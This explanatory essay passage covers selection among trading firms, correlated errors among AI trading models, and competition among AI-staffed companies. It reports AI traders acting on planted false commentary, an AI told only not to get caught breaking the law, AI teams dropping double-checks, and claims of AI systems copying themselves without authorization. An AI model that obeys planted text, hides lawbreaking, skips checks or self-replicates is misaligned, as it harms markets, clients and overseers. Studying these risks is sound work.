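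Selection can also change an industry in ways that none of its members intend. The Price equation, published by the geneticist George Price in 1970, separates this effect from changes that the members make themselves. For a population of trading firms it can be written as

$$\Delta\bar z = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(w_i, z_i)}{\bar w} + \frac{\operatorname{E}(w_i\,\Delta z_i)}{\bar w}$$

Here *z<sub>i</sub>* is some trait of firm *i*, such as its leverage, and *w<sub>i</sub>* is the factor by which its capital grows. The averages weight each firm by its share of the starting capital. The covariance term measures selection and is positive if firms with more of the trait grow faster. The other term adds up the changes firms make in their own trait, whether by learning, copying a rival, or obeying a lender.

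In a hypothetical example, half of an industry's capital belongs to firms with leverage of 2 to 1 and half to firms with leverage of 8 to 1. All the firms hold the same positions, which earn 2.5% a year after costs, so the first group makes 5% on its capital and the second makes 20%. The firms reinvest all their profits and keep their leverage constant. Weighted by capital, the average growth factor is 1.125 and the covariance between leverage and growth factor is 0.225, so average leverage rises by 0.225/1.125, or 0.2, in the first year.

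| Time | Capital at 2 to 1 | Capital at 8 to 1 | Average leverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | $100 million | $100 million | 5.0 |
| After 1 year | $105 million | $120 million | 5.2 |
| After 5 years | $128 million | $249 million | 6.0 |
| After 10 years | $163 million | $619 million | 6.8 |
| After a 10% loss on the positions | $130 million | $124 million | 4.9 |

For ten years the industry becomes steadily riskier, although no firm changes its policy. Then a 10% loss on the positions costs the cautious firms 20% of their capital and the bold firms 80%. A 12.5% loss would have wiped out the bold firms. Even without that, they end the period with less money than the cautious ones.

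Outside investors can make average leverage rise faster. If they add a dollar for every dollar of profit, it reaches 7.5 after ten years instead of 6.8. Investors who compared yearly returns would send most of their money to the more leveraged firms, which would lose the most in a crash. But the two groups have the same Sharpe ratio, because leverage multiplies excess return and volatility alike. If investors compared Sharpe ratios instead, they would have no reason to prefer the more leveraged firms, and only reinvested profits would raise the average.

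The Price equation is an identity, true of any population, so it can't show that selection caused a particular rise in leverage. A researcher would need each firm's capital and leverage over time to show that. Banks and regulators have some of these figures for their own clients or jurisdictions, but outsiders don't. The equation is still useful for comparing how large the two effects could be. If the cautious firms in the example had raised their leverage from 2 to 3 by the end of the first year, this would have added about 0.47 to average leverage, more than twice what selection added.

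### Why agreements to borrow less are unstable

Khandani and Lo argue that even if managers saw the danger and agreed to reduce leverage together, the agreement would not last. If everyone else cuts back, a forced sale becomes less likely, so borrowing more becomes safer and more profitable for any one firm. Lenders face the same temptation, because a prime broker that lends more generously than its rivals can win clients from them.

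Two firms are enough to show the problem. Suppose their positions earn 2.5% in an ordinary year and lose 10% in a year with an unwind. The chance of an unwind is 2% a year if both firms keep leverage at 4 to 1, 7% if one goes to 8 to 1, and 12% if both do. The table gives each firm's expected yearly return on capital.

| | Rival at 4 to 1 | Rival at 8 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Firm at 4 to 1 | 9% | 6.5% |
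| Firm at 8 to 1 | 13% | 8% |

Whatever the rival does, the firm expects to earn more at 8 to 1. The rival faces the same choice, so both choose 8 to 1. Each then expects to earn 8% instead of the 9% it could have expected if both had been cautious, and an unwind is six times as likely. This is a prisoner's dilemma. The numbers are invented, and if the danger of an unwind were much greater, each firm would expect to earn more by being cautious whatever the other did. Khandani and Lo's claim depends on each firm bearing only part of the danger it creates, which is plausible in an industry with many competitors.

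An agreement to limit leverage is harder to keep because firms don't publish their positions, so none of them could easily tell whether the others were complying. Khandani and Lo add that a fund's survival depends strongly on its performance, which leads managers and brokers into an "arms race" of rising leverage. A law could enforce a limit where a private agreement can't, but it would have to cover everyone. The American margin rules of 2007 did not, because broker-dealers could borrow far more than ordinary accounts.

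The prisoner's dilemma differs from selection in that it depends on managers comparing their options and choosing the better one. It would trap two firms even if neither could grow, shrink or close. In the earlier example, selection would raise average leverage even if every manager had picked a leverage ratio by tossing a coin. The two can reinforce each other in a real market, because a manager who resists borrowing more also ends up with a smaller share of the industry's capital.

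### Whether the people involved chose the risk

Managers, lenders and investors may have chosen this risk rather than been trapped into it, having decided that higher returns in most years are worth an occasional very bad week. Managers know that leverage magnifies losses, lenders set the limits, and investors can ask about both. Khandani and Lo accept this possibility. They write that August 2007 was "merely the cost of doing business" if managers, investors and creditors all understood the risks and were willing to bear them.

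They illustrate it with two gambles. One pays $75,000 or $25,000 with equal chances. The other has a 98% chance of paying $100,000 and a 2% chance of losing $1 million. The riskier gamble is worth $78,000 on average and the safer one $50,000, so a sensible person could choose either. Insurers who cover hurricanes and earthquakes take risks like the second gamble all the time, and they usually survive because they keep enough capital to pay for a disaster.

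But investors have to know which gamble they are being offered. A firm that takes the riskier one every year has a 55% chance of going thirty years without a loss. If the rare loss were $5 million instead of $1 million, the gamble would lose $2,000 a year on average, but the chance of a perfect record would still be 55%. An investor who judged by results alone could not distinguish the two versions, and would prefer either to the safer gamble. To tell them apart in advance, investors would have to examine the firm's positions and borrowing, which firms are reluctant to reveal.

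Khandani and Lo also point out a difference from insurance. Selling more hurricane insurance doesn't make a hurricane more likely, but putting more money into the same leveraged trades makes an unwind more likely and more severe. A firm could understand its own portfolio perfectly and still misjudge the danger, because much of the danger depends on what other firms hold.

Even so, deliberate choice probably explains more of the rise in leverage before 2007 than selection does, if leverage rose as much as Khandani and Lo suspect. To match the return it earned in 1998 at leverage of 2 to 1, the contrarian rule needed roughly 8 to 1 by 2006. Selection could not have produced so large a change unless firms with high leverage already held much of the capital. If firms at 8 to 1 had held 1% of the capital in 1998 and grown 20% a year, while the rest stayed at 2 to 1 and grew 5% a year, average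 leverage would have risen from 2.06 to only 2.17 by 2006. A manager can double a fund's leverage within days if its lenders agree. Khandani and Lo also attribute the rise to choice, suggesting that managers borrowed more to make up for falling returns.

Selection still influenced those choices. Managers raised leverage partly because investors might otherwise have left, and they judged what worked by looking at funds that had survived so far. If the funds that borrowed most have the best recent returns and no crash has come yet, a manager who carefully studies successful competitors will learn to borrow more. In the Price equation this counts as a change within firms, but it pushes leverage in the same direction as selection.

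Whether a change counts as learning or selection also depends on whether one looks at the firm or at its rules. Farmer describes Prediction Company's programs as the product of a long process of trial and error. If a firm tests a hundred rules, trades on the best five and drops two of them a year later, the firm has learned something, but its researchers have also selected among the rules. This selection can work much faster than selection among firms, because testing a rule that fails may take only some computer time. It can also go wrong, as selection among firms can, by favoring rules whose rare losses don't appear in the test data.

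Farmer suspects that experience and culture guide most traders' decisions more than fresh reasoning does, although real behavior mixes the two. The mix could matter most in a rare event, because traders have little experience of one. A population that changes only through profits and losses can't respond to an unwind until the losses arrive, but a trader who reasons about the possibility can cut leverage beforehand.

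Some of the people who bore the losses had no part in the decision. Khandani and Lo note that pension plans invest in hedge funds on behalf of members with very different tolerances for risk. A plan's trustees may have understood and accepted the risk, but a member close to retirement might have refused it.

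## Whether trading firms that use the same AI models act alike

Firms that buy the same data and hire from the same universities can make the same trades without copying one another. AI models could make this more common, because a few companies supply most of the leading ones. Two rivals that ask the same model which stocks to buy may get the same answer without knowing it.

### What trading firms say about their AI

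Large firms now talk openly about AI agents, programs that use a language model to carry out a task over many steps. Some investment teams at Citadel have built AI versions of themselves that do independent research, according to Hedgeweek's *Citadel, Bridgewater and Man Group expand AI use but warn against overreliance* (2026). Citadel still encourages its stock pickers to use AI to challenge ideas and prepare for meetings, rather than to come up with the investment case. Greg Bond, Man Group's chief investment officer, warned of "cognitive surrender," in which employees depend too heavily on AI output.

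Robinson (2026), in *Citadel Securities, Two Sigma and Bridgewater Detail AI Use Cases*, describes talks that staff at several firms gave in October. Bridgewater's agents suggest research questions to its investors, using the firm's own research and more than 100 million documents from 135 outside sources. The investors choose which questions to pursue, and the system saves their findings for later use. The same documents support AI-generated economic forecasts and investment signals. Coatue, another investment firm, has kept decades of notes on its decisions and their results that its AI systems can use.

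Robinson thinks firms have become more public partly because they need to recruit AI researchers, so these talks probably show AI at its most impressive. The talks also don't show how much actual trading depends on any one model. But they suggest that large firms combine AI with private documents and human judgment, whereas most experiments on AI traders give every trader the same information and let the model decide alone.

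### Measuring shared error

*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) tested whether different models deviate from good trading in the same way. One of the researchers was Andrew Lo, who co-wrote the studies of August 2007. The researchers gave seven models 64 invented scenarios, which varied the gap between a stock's price and its worth, its recent price trend, its volatility, and analysts' views. Each model answered every scenario five times, and the researchers averaged the answers.

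If a stock is worth $120 and costs $100, any good trader should buy it, so two models that both buy may simply both be right. To remove this kind of agreement, Ross and colleagues estimated how strongly each model usually responded to the price gap:

$$a_i = \lambda_i G + r_i$$

Here *a<sub>i</sub>* is the amount model *i* trades, *G* the gap between worth and price, *λ<sub>i</sub>* the strength of the model's usual response to the gap, and *r<sub>i</sub>* the remainder. If a model usually buys two shares for each dollar of gap, it should buy 40 shares when the gap is $20. If it buys 50, the remainder is 10. The researchers checked whether different models had high remainders in the same scenarios.

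If the remainders of *N* models each have variance *σ*² and an average correlation of *ρ*, the variance of their average is

$$\frac{(1-\rho)\,\sigma^2}{N} + \rho\,\sigma^2$$

The first term shrinks as more models are added, because their individual differences cancel out. The second term stays the same, so the variance of the average can't fall below it. In the experiment, a single model had a variance of 0.021 and the second term was 0.010, which implies a correlation of about 0.48. Averaging eight models would lower the variance to about 0.011. If the remainders were independent, it would fall to 0.003.

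Pairs of more capable models had more strongly correlated remainders. This held whether Ross and colleagues measured capability with a test of knowledge and reasoning or with ratings based on people's preferences between models' answers. Whether two models came from the same company made no measurable difference.

The link with capability is less certain than these statistics suggest. The 21 pairs came from only seven models, so each model appears in six pairs and one unusual model could create much of the pattern. The two measures of capability also give very different results for one model on the paper's list, GPT-5.4-nano, which is near the bottom on the test and near the top in the ratings.

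The remainder also includes more than error, because the calculation removes only the response to the price gap. If two models both buy a little more after favorable analyst reports, their remainders become correlated even if buying more was sensible. More capable models may also answer with less random noise, which would raise the correlation without any change in how they react to the market.

### AI traders who read the same false commentary

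Ross and colleagues also simulated a market for one stock to see when similar behavior does harm. The stock was worth $100 for the first third of the simulation, $120 for the second, and $90 for the last. At the start, all the traders bought and sold at random. The researchers then replaced more and more of them with copies of a single AI model, using a different model in each set of runs.

The more AI traders there were, the closer the price stayed to the stock's value. When all the traders were AIs, the average pricing error was $1.33 with Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, $1.69 with Claude Haiku 4.5 and $2.10 with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet was the most capable of the three, but it traded the most cautiously on a given gap between price and value, so prices took longer to adjust.

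In another version, every trader read eight comments each round, all claiming that the stock's stated value was 25% to 30% too high. Pricing errors in a market of only AI traders were then five to seven times as large as those in a market of random traders. Only 42% of Sonnet's orders moved the price in the right direction, compared with 54% for Haiku and 68% for Gemini. When the comments were ordinary and conflicting, all of the three models' orders moved the price in the right direction.

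The false comments also told the traders to act on the lower value, so the experiment partly measured how readily each model follows instructions. Because each market contained only one AI model, the experiment can't show whether a mixture of models would have done better. It is therefore stronger evidence about the danger of sharing a false source than of sharing a model.

Using different models may do little to protect firms against false news. In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, Wang and Saxena (2026) tested three models from different companies, and all three sold an entire position after one fake headline. In a simulated market with 400 traders who reacted this way, the headline caused a crash in every run. Automatic halts and loss limits that did not rely on the model's judgment prevented the crash.

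### How many forecasters ten agents are worth

The variance floor can also be expressed as the number of independent forecasters that a group is worth:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho}$$

The average forecast of *N* agents with correlation *ρ* has the same variance as the average of *N*<sub>eff</sub> independent forecasts. Ten agents are equivalent to ten independent ones when *ρ* is 0, but to only one when *ρ* is 1. As *N* grows, *N*<sub>eff</sub> approaches 1/*ρ*. At the correlation of 0.48 in the trading scenarios, even a thousand models would be equivalent to only about two independent ones.

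*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) applies the formula to copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small public model, that bet on the answers to quiz questions. The copies' errors had a correlation of 0.70, so ten copies were equivalent to 10/(1 + 9 × 0.70), or about 1.37, independent copies. A thousand would be equivalent to 1.43. The ten-agent market chose the right answer 67.6% of the time, compared with 70.2% for one agent alone. Markets with up to 40 agents did no better.

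These questions were designed to catch common misconceptions, and models trained on similar text would probably share them. The figure of 1.4 illustrates the formula, but it may therefore be too low for forecasts of stock returns.

Part of the correlation comes from a late stage of training, in which developers teach a model to favor answers that evaluators prefer. Begin and colleagues compared the Tulu 3 models before and after this stage. The correlation between copies rose from 0.56 to 0.80 for the small version and from 0.47 to 0.75 for the large one. The large version's accuracy also rose, from 68% to 78%, so a firm that avoided this training to make its agents more varied could get worse forecasts.

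Models from different companies also make similar errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini to estimate the probability of 568 events from the forecasting site Metaculus. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, so the three models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters. Spiro contrasts this with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among people.

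However, the figures for people come from other research, and the way Spiro measures error raises the correlation. Each error is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every forecaster. Two forecasters who always give probabilities near 50% will both be about 50 percentage points too low when the event happens and about 50 too high when it doesn't, so their errors will be almost perfectly correlated even if they reasoned independently.

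### Daily calls on real stocks

Real stock recommendations show even closer agreement. From February to November 2026, a trading system asked Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek separately for daily recommendations on 24 large American stocks, mostly in technology. Zhang (2026) found in *Unanimously Bullish* that when all three models rated the same stock on the same day, they all rated it a Buy more than 95% of the time. Their errors had a correlation of 0.96, which made the three models equivalent to only 1.03 independent voters.

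Their majority vote was right 59.9% of the time, about the same as one model alone. If three voters are each right with probability *p* and make independent errors, their majority is right with probability 3*p*² − 2*p*³, which is 64.9% when *p* is 0.601.

The correlation is probably exaggerated because Zhang did not count a Hold as a call. If DeepSeek's output was Sell and Claude's was Hold, Zhang left that day out. DeepSeek made 746 calls, 205 of them Sells, but all three models made a call on the same stock in only 189 cases. Of the 161 cases that Zhang sorted by market conditions, just six included a Sell from any model. The models rarely gave opposite advice, but they differed much more in when to trade. After the market had fallen, 98% of Claude's calls were still Buys, compared with 68% of DeepSeek's.

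### Less herding and smaller bubbles

Other experiments suggest that AI traders could make markets calmer. In economics, herding often means ignoring one's own information to follow other traders. Hansen and Lee (2025), economists at the Federal Reserve, repeated a classic herding experiment with AI agents. The agents relied more on their own information and herded less than the professionals in the original study, according to *Shared Models, Selective Trading, and Order Flow* (Li and Bandyopadhyay, 2026).

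AI traders could still act alike without herding. If each agent has a different private clue and trusts it, the agents will make different trades. But if they all read the same news and interpret it the same way, they will make the same trade even if they ignore one another. Less herding would help stop one trader's mistake from spreading, but many traders could still make the same mistake at once.

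*LLM Trading* (Henning, Ojha and colleagues, 2025) tested AI models in a laboratory market where human traders often produce bubbles. The asset was always worth 14 units, which traders could work out from its dividends and the interest rate on cash. In markets with human traders, the average price was typically wrong by about 21 units. Twenty copies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept it within about 0.7 units of 14, and twenty copies of the older GPT-3.5 kept it within about 5. In three markets that each mixed six models, prices stayed close to 14 in two, and a bubble formed in the third.

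The AI traders also varied less in their strategies than people did. This similarity was useful in the experiment because traders could calculate the right price, and the models mostly did so correctly. Real stocks have no such formula, so similar traders could agree on a wrong price. The experiment is still good evidence that people are a poor benchmark for stability, because human traders produced larger bubbles despite their more varied strategies.

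Li and Bandyopadhyay come closest to directly comparing traders that share a model with traders that use different ones. They simulated markets with 15 traders who received news that a company would issue new shares. In the three rounds after the news, the traders sent only buy orders when they all used Mistral and only sell orders when they all used Qwen, in all 30 runs for each model. When five traders each used Mistral, Qwen and Llama, the orders were all buys or all sells in only 4 of 30 runs.

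Two firms using Mistral would therefore have competed to buy the shares, while a firm using Mistral and one using Qwen could have traded with each other. But using different models did not guarantee a mix of buy and sell orders. When Li and Bandyopadhyay added an explanation to an announcement about layoffs, Mistral's share of the orders rose from 17.5% to 57.4%, and the group went from net selling to net buying. These were small models, and the trading scenarios suggest that more capable ones might differ less.

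### Evidence from real markets

ChatGPT outages offer a way to study its influence on real investors. *When ChatGPT Stops Talking* (He, 2026) examined 21 outages during American trading hours in 2023 and 2024. For 2,340 stocks popular with small investors, the paper compared each five-minute period of an outage with the same time of day on the five previous trading days.

Small investors traded about 5.6% less during ChatGPT outages, and stocks moved together less. The strongest common pattern in stock returns accounted for 11.4% of their variation across the market, versus 17.0% in the comparison periods. Volatility from market-wide movements was 27.5% lower. When ChatGPT was working, heavy selling by small investors predicted a further fall in prices over the next few minutes and a reversal within days, as one would expect if they had overreacted together.

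A 5.6% drop in small investors' trading seems too small to explain such a large fall in market-wide volatility. Because the study covers only 21 outages, other events in the comparison periods may explain some of the difference. The most direct measure of whether small investors acted alike, how one-sided their orders were, showed no statistically clear change. The study supports the idea that a shared AI tool makes investors act more alike, but it probably overstates the effect.

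*Large Language Models, Price Discovery, and the Limits to Adoption* also uses outages but finds a benefit from ChatGPT, as prices absorbed information more slowly when it was down. The benefit peaked about ten and a half months after ChatGPT's launch, which fits a model in which wider use adds both information and shared errors. Zhang cites a study by Wang (2026) in which orders for the stock of hard-to-analyze companies became more one-sided after the launch.

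None of these studies uses data on quantitative firms' orders. Small investors often use a public chatbot without private data or risk controls, so their trades should depend more directly on its answers than quantitative firms' trades do. Some small investors now also let AI place their orders. Robinhood reported more than 150,000 such accounts by September 2026, according to Wang and Saxena.

### What a firm can change cheaply

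Two firms' AI systems can give similar answers because they share a model, a prompt (the instructions given to the model) or data. Ross and colleagues separate the effect of sharing a model from that of sharing everything else. In their framework, traders using different models are correlated only because of what all the traders share, such as the information they receive, and any additional correlation between traders using the same model comes from that model.

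In the quiz experiment, the correlation was 0.68 between copies of the same model and 0.40 between different models. Sharing a model therefore accounts for 0.28 of the correlation, and 0.40 would remain if every firm chose a different model. The remaining correlation includes the effect of similar training text, which a firm can't change by switching suppliers.

Prompts are the easiest to vary, since a firm can write new ones in an afternoon. A firm can also easily change the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's answers are. The table shows what Begin and colleagues achieved with each change.

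| Change | Correlation before | Correlation after | Value of ten agents after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten prompts with different roles, such as skeptic or subject expert | 0.60 | 0.44 | 2.0 forecasters |
| A range of temperatures | 0.60 | 0.45 | 2.0 forecasters |
| Different models | 0.68 | 0.40 | 2.2 forecasters |

Varying the temperature reduced accuracy, but the role prompts did not. Using a second supplier's model costs little compared with training one, although the studies of more capable models suggest that it may help less than the table implies.

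Variety within a firm does not necessarily make the firm different from its rivals. Suppose two firms each average the answers of ten agents, and any two of the twenty agents have a correlation of 0.44. The correlation between the firms' averages is

$$\frac{0.44}{0.44+0.56/10} \approx 0.89$$

Averaging the outputs of many agents removes each agent's quirks and leaves what they all have in common. A firm that does this could therefore trade more like its competitors than a firm that relies on one agent. To differ from its competitors, it needs prompts, models or data that they don't use.

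Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Agent Observability in Finance* that suppliers can update a rented model while clients are using it, so a firm may be running a version it hasn't tested. An update could change many clients' trades at about the same time, much as a revision to a commercial risk model that many firms use can. American banking regulators' new guidance on managing model risk doesn't cover AI agents.

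Private data is the most expensive way for a firm to differ from its rivals, and probably the most reliable. A rival that rents the same model can't get Bridgewater's own research or Coatue's decades of notes. Hedgeweek's *No, AI isn't lowering the barrier to entry for quant hedge funds* (2026) argues that data, infrastructure and capital still decide who succeeds. Firms have a financial reason to pay for such data, because an AI signal that rivals share should lose its value faster, as Meng and Chen assume in their half-life formula. But the 135 outside sources in Bridgewater's collection may also sell to its competitors, and a false report in one of them could reach many firms at once, whichever models they use.

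## What trading suggests about competition among organizations staffed by AI

Economists have long compared competition between companies with natural selection. A well-known weakness of the comparison is that companies can't reproduce themselves accurately. Two trading firms that rent the same AI model still differ in their people, data and habits. But if AI systems did all of a company's work, its owner could copy the staff too, and a successful company could multiply almost unchanged.

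### Why ordinary companies barely evolve

Yudkowsky (2007), in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*, grants that companies compete, fail and occasionally spin off new ones. But evolution also requires offspring to resemble their parents, and Yudkowsky doubts that spin-offs resemble the companies they came from. Much of a company's personality comes from its top executives, who can't be copied into a spin-off. DNA copies itself with about one error per 100 million letters, so a useful gene lasts long enough for it to spread through a population and for other genes to build on it. Even with such accurate copying, the spread is slow, and Yudkowsky gives a figure of 768 generations for a gene with a 3% advantage.

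A simple model helps to explain why accuracy matters so much. Suppose selection improves the average company by one unit per generation, and each new generation keeps a fraction *h* of all the improvement so far. The total improvement *G* stops growing when each generation loses as much as selection adds, so that *G* = *h*(*G* + 1), or

$$G = \frac{h}{1-h}$$

| Share of improvement kept (*h*) | Largest possible total | Generations to get halfway |
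|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 unit | 1 |
| 80% | 4 units | 3 |
| 90% | 9 units | 7 |
| 99% | 99 units | 69 |

At 80% copying accuracy, a thousand generations of selection achieve no more than four would with perfect copying. At 99%, the limit is far higher, but companies that reproduced once a decade would need almost 700 years to get halfway to it. Yudkowsky therefore lists both frequent births and accurate inheritance as requirements.

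Bankruptcy removes bad companies, which makes competent ones more common among those that remain. Yudkowsky compares this to the night sky, where the stars that burn longest are the likeliest to be visible, but stars that form later don't inherit whatever made those stars last. He thinks that people design most of what is complicated about a company, and that bankruptcy adds only a few bits of information about which designs work. (Picking one option out of two takes one bit, and one out of four takes two.) About 3.4% of hedge funds closed in 2025, which adds even less information, at most 0.05 bits.

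Some readers of the essay disagreed. One pointed out that selection can do great damage without building anything complicated. If a self-copying machine loses the part that makes it stop copying, one round of selection is enough for its descendants to take over. Another noted that companies can copy a successful idea without reproducing. A third replied that American manufacturers had been very slow to adopt statistical quality control, which advocates had promoted since the 1930s.

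The point about the self-copying machine applies to trading. Leverage is a single number, and in the earlier example, highly leveraged firms came to hold most of an industry's capital within ten years although no firm reproduced. Yudkowsky's argument therefore gives good reason to doubt that competition alone could design a complex organization, but much less reason to doubt that competition could favor organizations that lack a safeguard.

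### Staff that an owner can copy exactly

Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, considers hypothetical software that imitates a particular human brain closely enough to do that person's job. An employer could save such a worker at its most rested and focused, start a copy for each short task, and delete the copy afterwards. The employer could also teach thousands of copies by different methods, test them all, and copy the best performers to make the next generation. Regularly replacing workers with fresh copies would also keep their values from drifting. These practices require copies that accept deletion. Shulman calls groups of such copies superorganisms and expects them to outcompete workers who care about their own survival.

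Dwarkesh Patel applies similar reasoning to AI in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025). A company could copy its best engineers, or a whole team that works well together, and assign the copies to a thousand projects. Copies of the chief executive could fill every management post and pass what they learned back to the original. Patel quotes Gwern Branwen, who wrote *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, on why excellent companies don't already multiply and take over the economy: they consist of people, who are not "easily copied widgets or strands of DNA." Companies made of software would not have this problem. Patel is only 25% sure that automated firms will work roughly as described.

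In the model above, exact copying would bring *h* close to 100%, and a generation could last hours instead of years. But selection has no effect among identical workers. Yudkowsky makes this point about tiny self-copying machines. If designers encrypt the building instructions so that any error scrambles them, the machines that work will be exact copies of one another and will barely evolve.

An automated company would therefore have to create differences on purpose, by changing its workers' training, instructions or tools, and could then keep whatever worked. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research notes that AI systems could pass on traits they had acquired, and could improve by design instead of by lucky mutations. Choosing the best of 1,000 altered teams supplies up to ten bits of information, about 200 times as much as a year of hedge fund closures.

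Patel and Shulman mostly describe owners who copy their own AI staff. Trading firms can already copy their own code from one desk to another, but they have far more trouble copying a rival's. Exact copying might therefore help the best company grow more than it helps competitors catch up.

### Whether competition would favor harmful traits

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) argues that AI systems will meet the usual conditions for natural selection because companies will adapt them to different jobs, later versions will resemble earlier ones, and companies with weaker systems will copy better ones. Suppose one company tells its AI never to break the law, and another tells its AI not to get caught breaking it. The second AI has all the first one's options and more, so it should generally do better. Hendrycks calls an AI selfish if its behavior helps it spread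 at the expense of others, whether or not it intends this.

A company could largely abandon double-checking without anyone deciding to. Suppose it has 1,000 AI teams, and 10% of them have stopped double-checking their work. Those teams finish sooner, and because the company copies its fastest teams, their number grows by 20% a month relative to the rest. After one year they make up half of all teams, and after two years about 90%. The company's output rises the whole time.

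In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry and Friederich object that Hendrycks starts from a broad definition of natural selection but draws conclusions that hold only for a narrower kind. Blind selection in the wild tends to produce selfish animals. Dog breeding also involves variation, inheritance and unequal reproduction, yet it has produced many gentle and obedient dogs, because people decide which dogs have puppies. Boudry and Friederich expect people to choose among AI systems similarly and reject any that seem deceptive or power-seeking. They don't claim this guarantees safety, since people also breed fighting dogs. They agree with Hendrycks that AI systems that copied themselves and competed without supervision could be a grave danger.

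The company with the careless teams controls every copy, so in Boudry and Friederich's terms its teams are domesticated. Carelessness spreads because the company selects for speed and doesn't measure double-checking. Darwin called it unconscious selection when people change a species by favoring certain animals without planning the result. Something similar happened to quantitative funds before August 2007. Investors and managers decided which funds grew, but they judged funds by returns and couldn't see the risk that the funds shared.

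In *Evolvable AI* (2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in open environments. Boudry accepts the distinction in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), but thinks ecosystem scenarios are further off than they suggest. Their *Reply to Boudry* (2026) answers that AI systems have already copied themselves without authorization by exploiting weaknesses in computers. The breeder scenario is more relevant to companies as long as owners decide how many copies of an AI system to pay for.

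Boudry and Friederich also object that companies borrow ideas from competitors, which mixes their lines of descent and weakens natural selection. Suppose firms with half of an industry's capital use a practice that raises their growth from 5% to 20% a year. After a year, faster growth alone raises the practice's share of the capital from 50% to 53%. If a fifth of the remaining capital then switches to the practice, its share reaches 63%. Copying spreads the practice much faster than growth does, but it also reduces the inventors' lead. Trading fits this pattern, since strategies come and go faster than firms do. An automated company that copied its own AI staff and kept them secret would come closer to biological descent than any trading firm does.

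### Gains that depend on being rare

Once enough money follows a trading rule, the rule earns nothing beyond its costs. Some of an automated company's best ideas would probably also lose their value once enough competitors used them. For example, a negotiating tactic may work only on people who haven't seen it before, and only one advertiser can have the top place on a search page.

Shulman reaches a similar conclusion about labor. If an improved worker copied itself as often as it could, wages would fall until they barely covered the cost of running the computers, and whoever paid for the improvement would earn little from it. An owner who controlled all the copies would make fewer of them, just as the sole owner of a trading strategy stops adding money long before the profit runs out.

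Traders compete for a limited mispricing, but many useful practices still work when every firm adopts them. Suppose it costs $100 to prepare a company's accounts, including a normal profit, and a better method cuts this to $80. The first firm to use the method can still charge $100 and keep the extra $20. Once every firm uses it, competition lowers the price to about $80 and the extra profit disappears, much as alpha does. Firms still need the method, though, because going back to the old one would lose them $20 on every job, whereas a trader loses nothing by dropping an exhausted rule.

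Selection can therefore improve accounting more than trading. A useful accounting method can spread to every firm and stay in use, so later improvements build on it. Traders have to keep replacing their rules just to earn what they earned before. Alpha decay is a reasonable guide to how an innovator's extra profit shrinks, but not to whether an industry as a whole gets better at its work.

### Advantages that remain hard to copy

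When every firm knows a trading rule, the profit goes to those that have something else their rivals lack. *The Intelligence Consolidation*, by tmychow, gives the example of the chain of microwave towers that carries prices between cities. The technique is common knowledge, but there are few good sites for towers and the profit from being fastest is limited, so a latecomer may decide not to compete. Patel expects something similar among automated companies. General Motors could match Tesla's engineers by copying equally skilled AI workers, but it would still lack Tesla's self-driving model and the millions of hours of driving used to train it. If skilled labor becomes cheap to copy, data and intellectual property become more valuable.

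These assets may leak too. In a later essay, quoted on the Dwarkesh Podcast site, Patel notes that the leading AI companies keep overtaking one another and suggests that poaching, rumors or reverse engineering may have canceled any one company's lead so far. AI staff could make leaks worse. Jane Street accused two former traders of using what they remembered, but a stolen copy of an AI team would contain everything the team knew, including its failed experiments.

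Copying a trading strategy does not reproduce the fund that uses it. Similarly, a thief who copied an organization's entire AI staff would still need customers, licenses, contracts and capital, which do not come with the software.

Advantages of this kind also make selection less precise. A company that grows because it has exclusive data will make more copies of its AI staff, along with any bad habits that didn't help it grow. Biologists call it hitchhiking when a gene spreads this way, only because it sits close to a useful one. A harmful trait could therefore become common without giving anyone the competitive edge that Hendrycks describes. But a company that its rivals can't easily copy can work more carefully, because it won't lose all its customers by being a little slower.

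### Luck and controlled tests

An automated company that copied last month's most profitable team could easily be rewarding luck, as funds often do when they back last year's winner. But it could also run experiments that traders can't. A trader has only one history to learn from and can't replay 2007 a thousand times to see how often a strategy survives. Shulman's employer can give thousands of copies the same task. If one version of an AI worker gets 90% of tasks right and another gets 92%, the expected gap between them reaches two standard errors after about 1,600 tasks each, which a large company might complete in an afternoon.

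Luck matters again if the company tests many versions at once. If 1,000 versions are all exactly 90% accurate and each does 1,600 tasks, the best will score about 92%. A trader who picks the best of 1,000 rules has the same problem and may have to wait years for fresh data. The company can give the winner another 1,600 tasks and check the answers, so its fast feedback is much less misleading.

A company cannot repeat many of its largest decisions, such as entering a new market, a thousand times to find out how often they succeed. Patel, following Branwen, argues that a company's internal planning needs an outside check, and that profits and losses provide one that is slow but unbiased. One company's profits and losses over a few years are also very noisy. Trading gives some reason to doubt that they are unbiased, because a fund can report good profits for years before a rare loss.

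### Rewards for hidden risk

In a hypothetical industry, one group of companies uses AI systems that obey every law, and its capital grows 10% a year. A second group's systems take illegal shortcuts, and its capital grows 12% a year, but each year there is a 3% chance that a scandal destroys the whole group. Allowing for that risk, the second group's expected growth is only about 9% a year (0.97 × 1.12 ≈ 1.09). But there is a 74% chance that no scandal happens within ten years, and the companies that take shortcuts will then be 20% larger than the others. Anyone who then copies the biggest companies will copy the shortcuts too.

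Shulman explains why companies might adopt a dangerous change even if they understood the danger. A change to the workers' software might make them more productive but also more likely to go insane or change their values. If competition has already pushed wages down to the cost of computing, companies that refuse the change can't afford to keep running. This argument depends on extremely strong competition, since a company with a comfortable profit could refuse.

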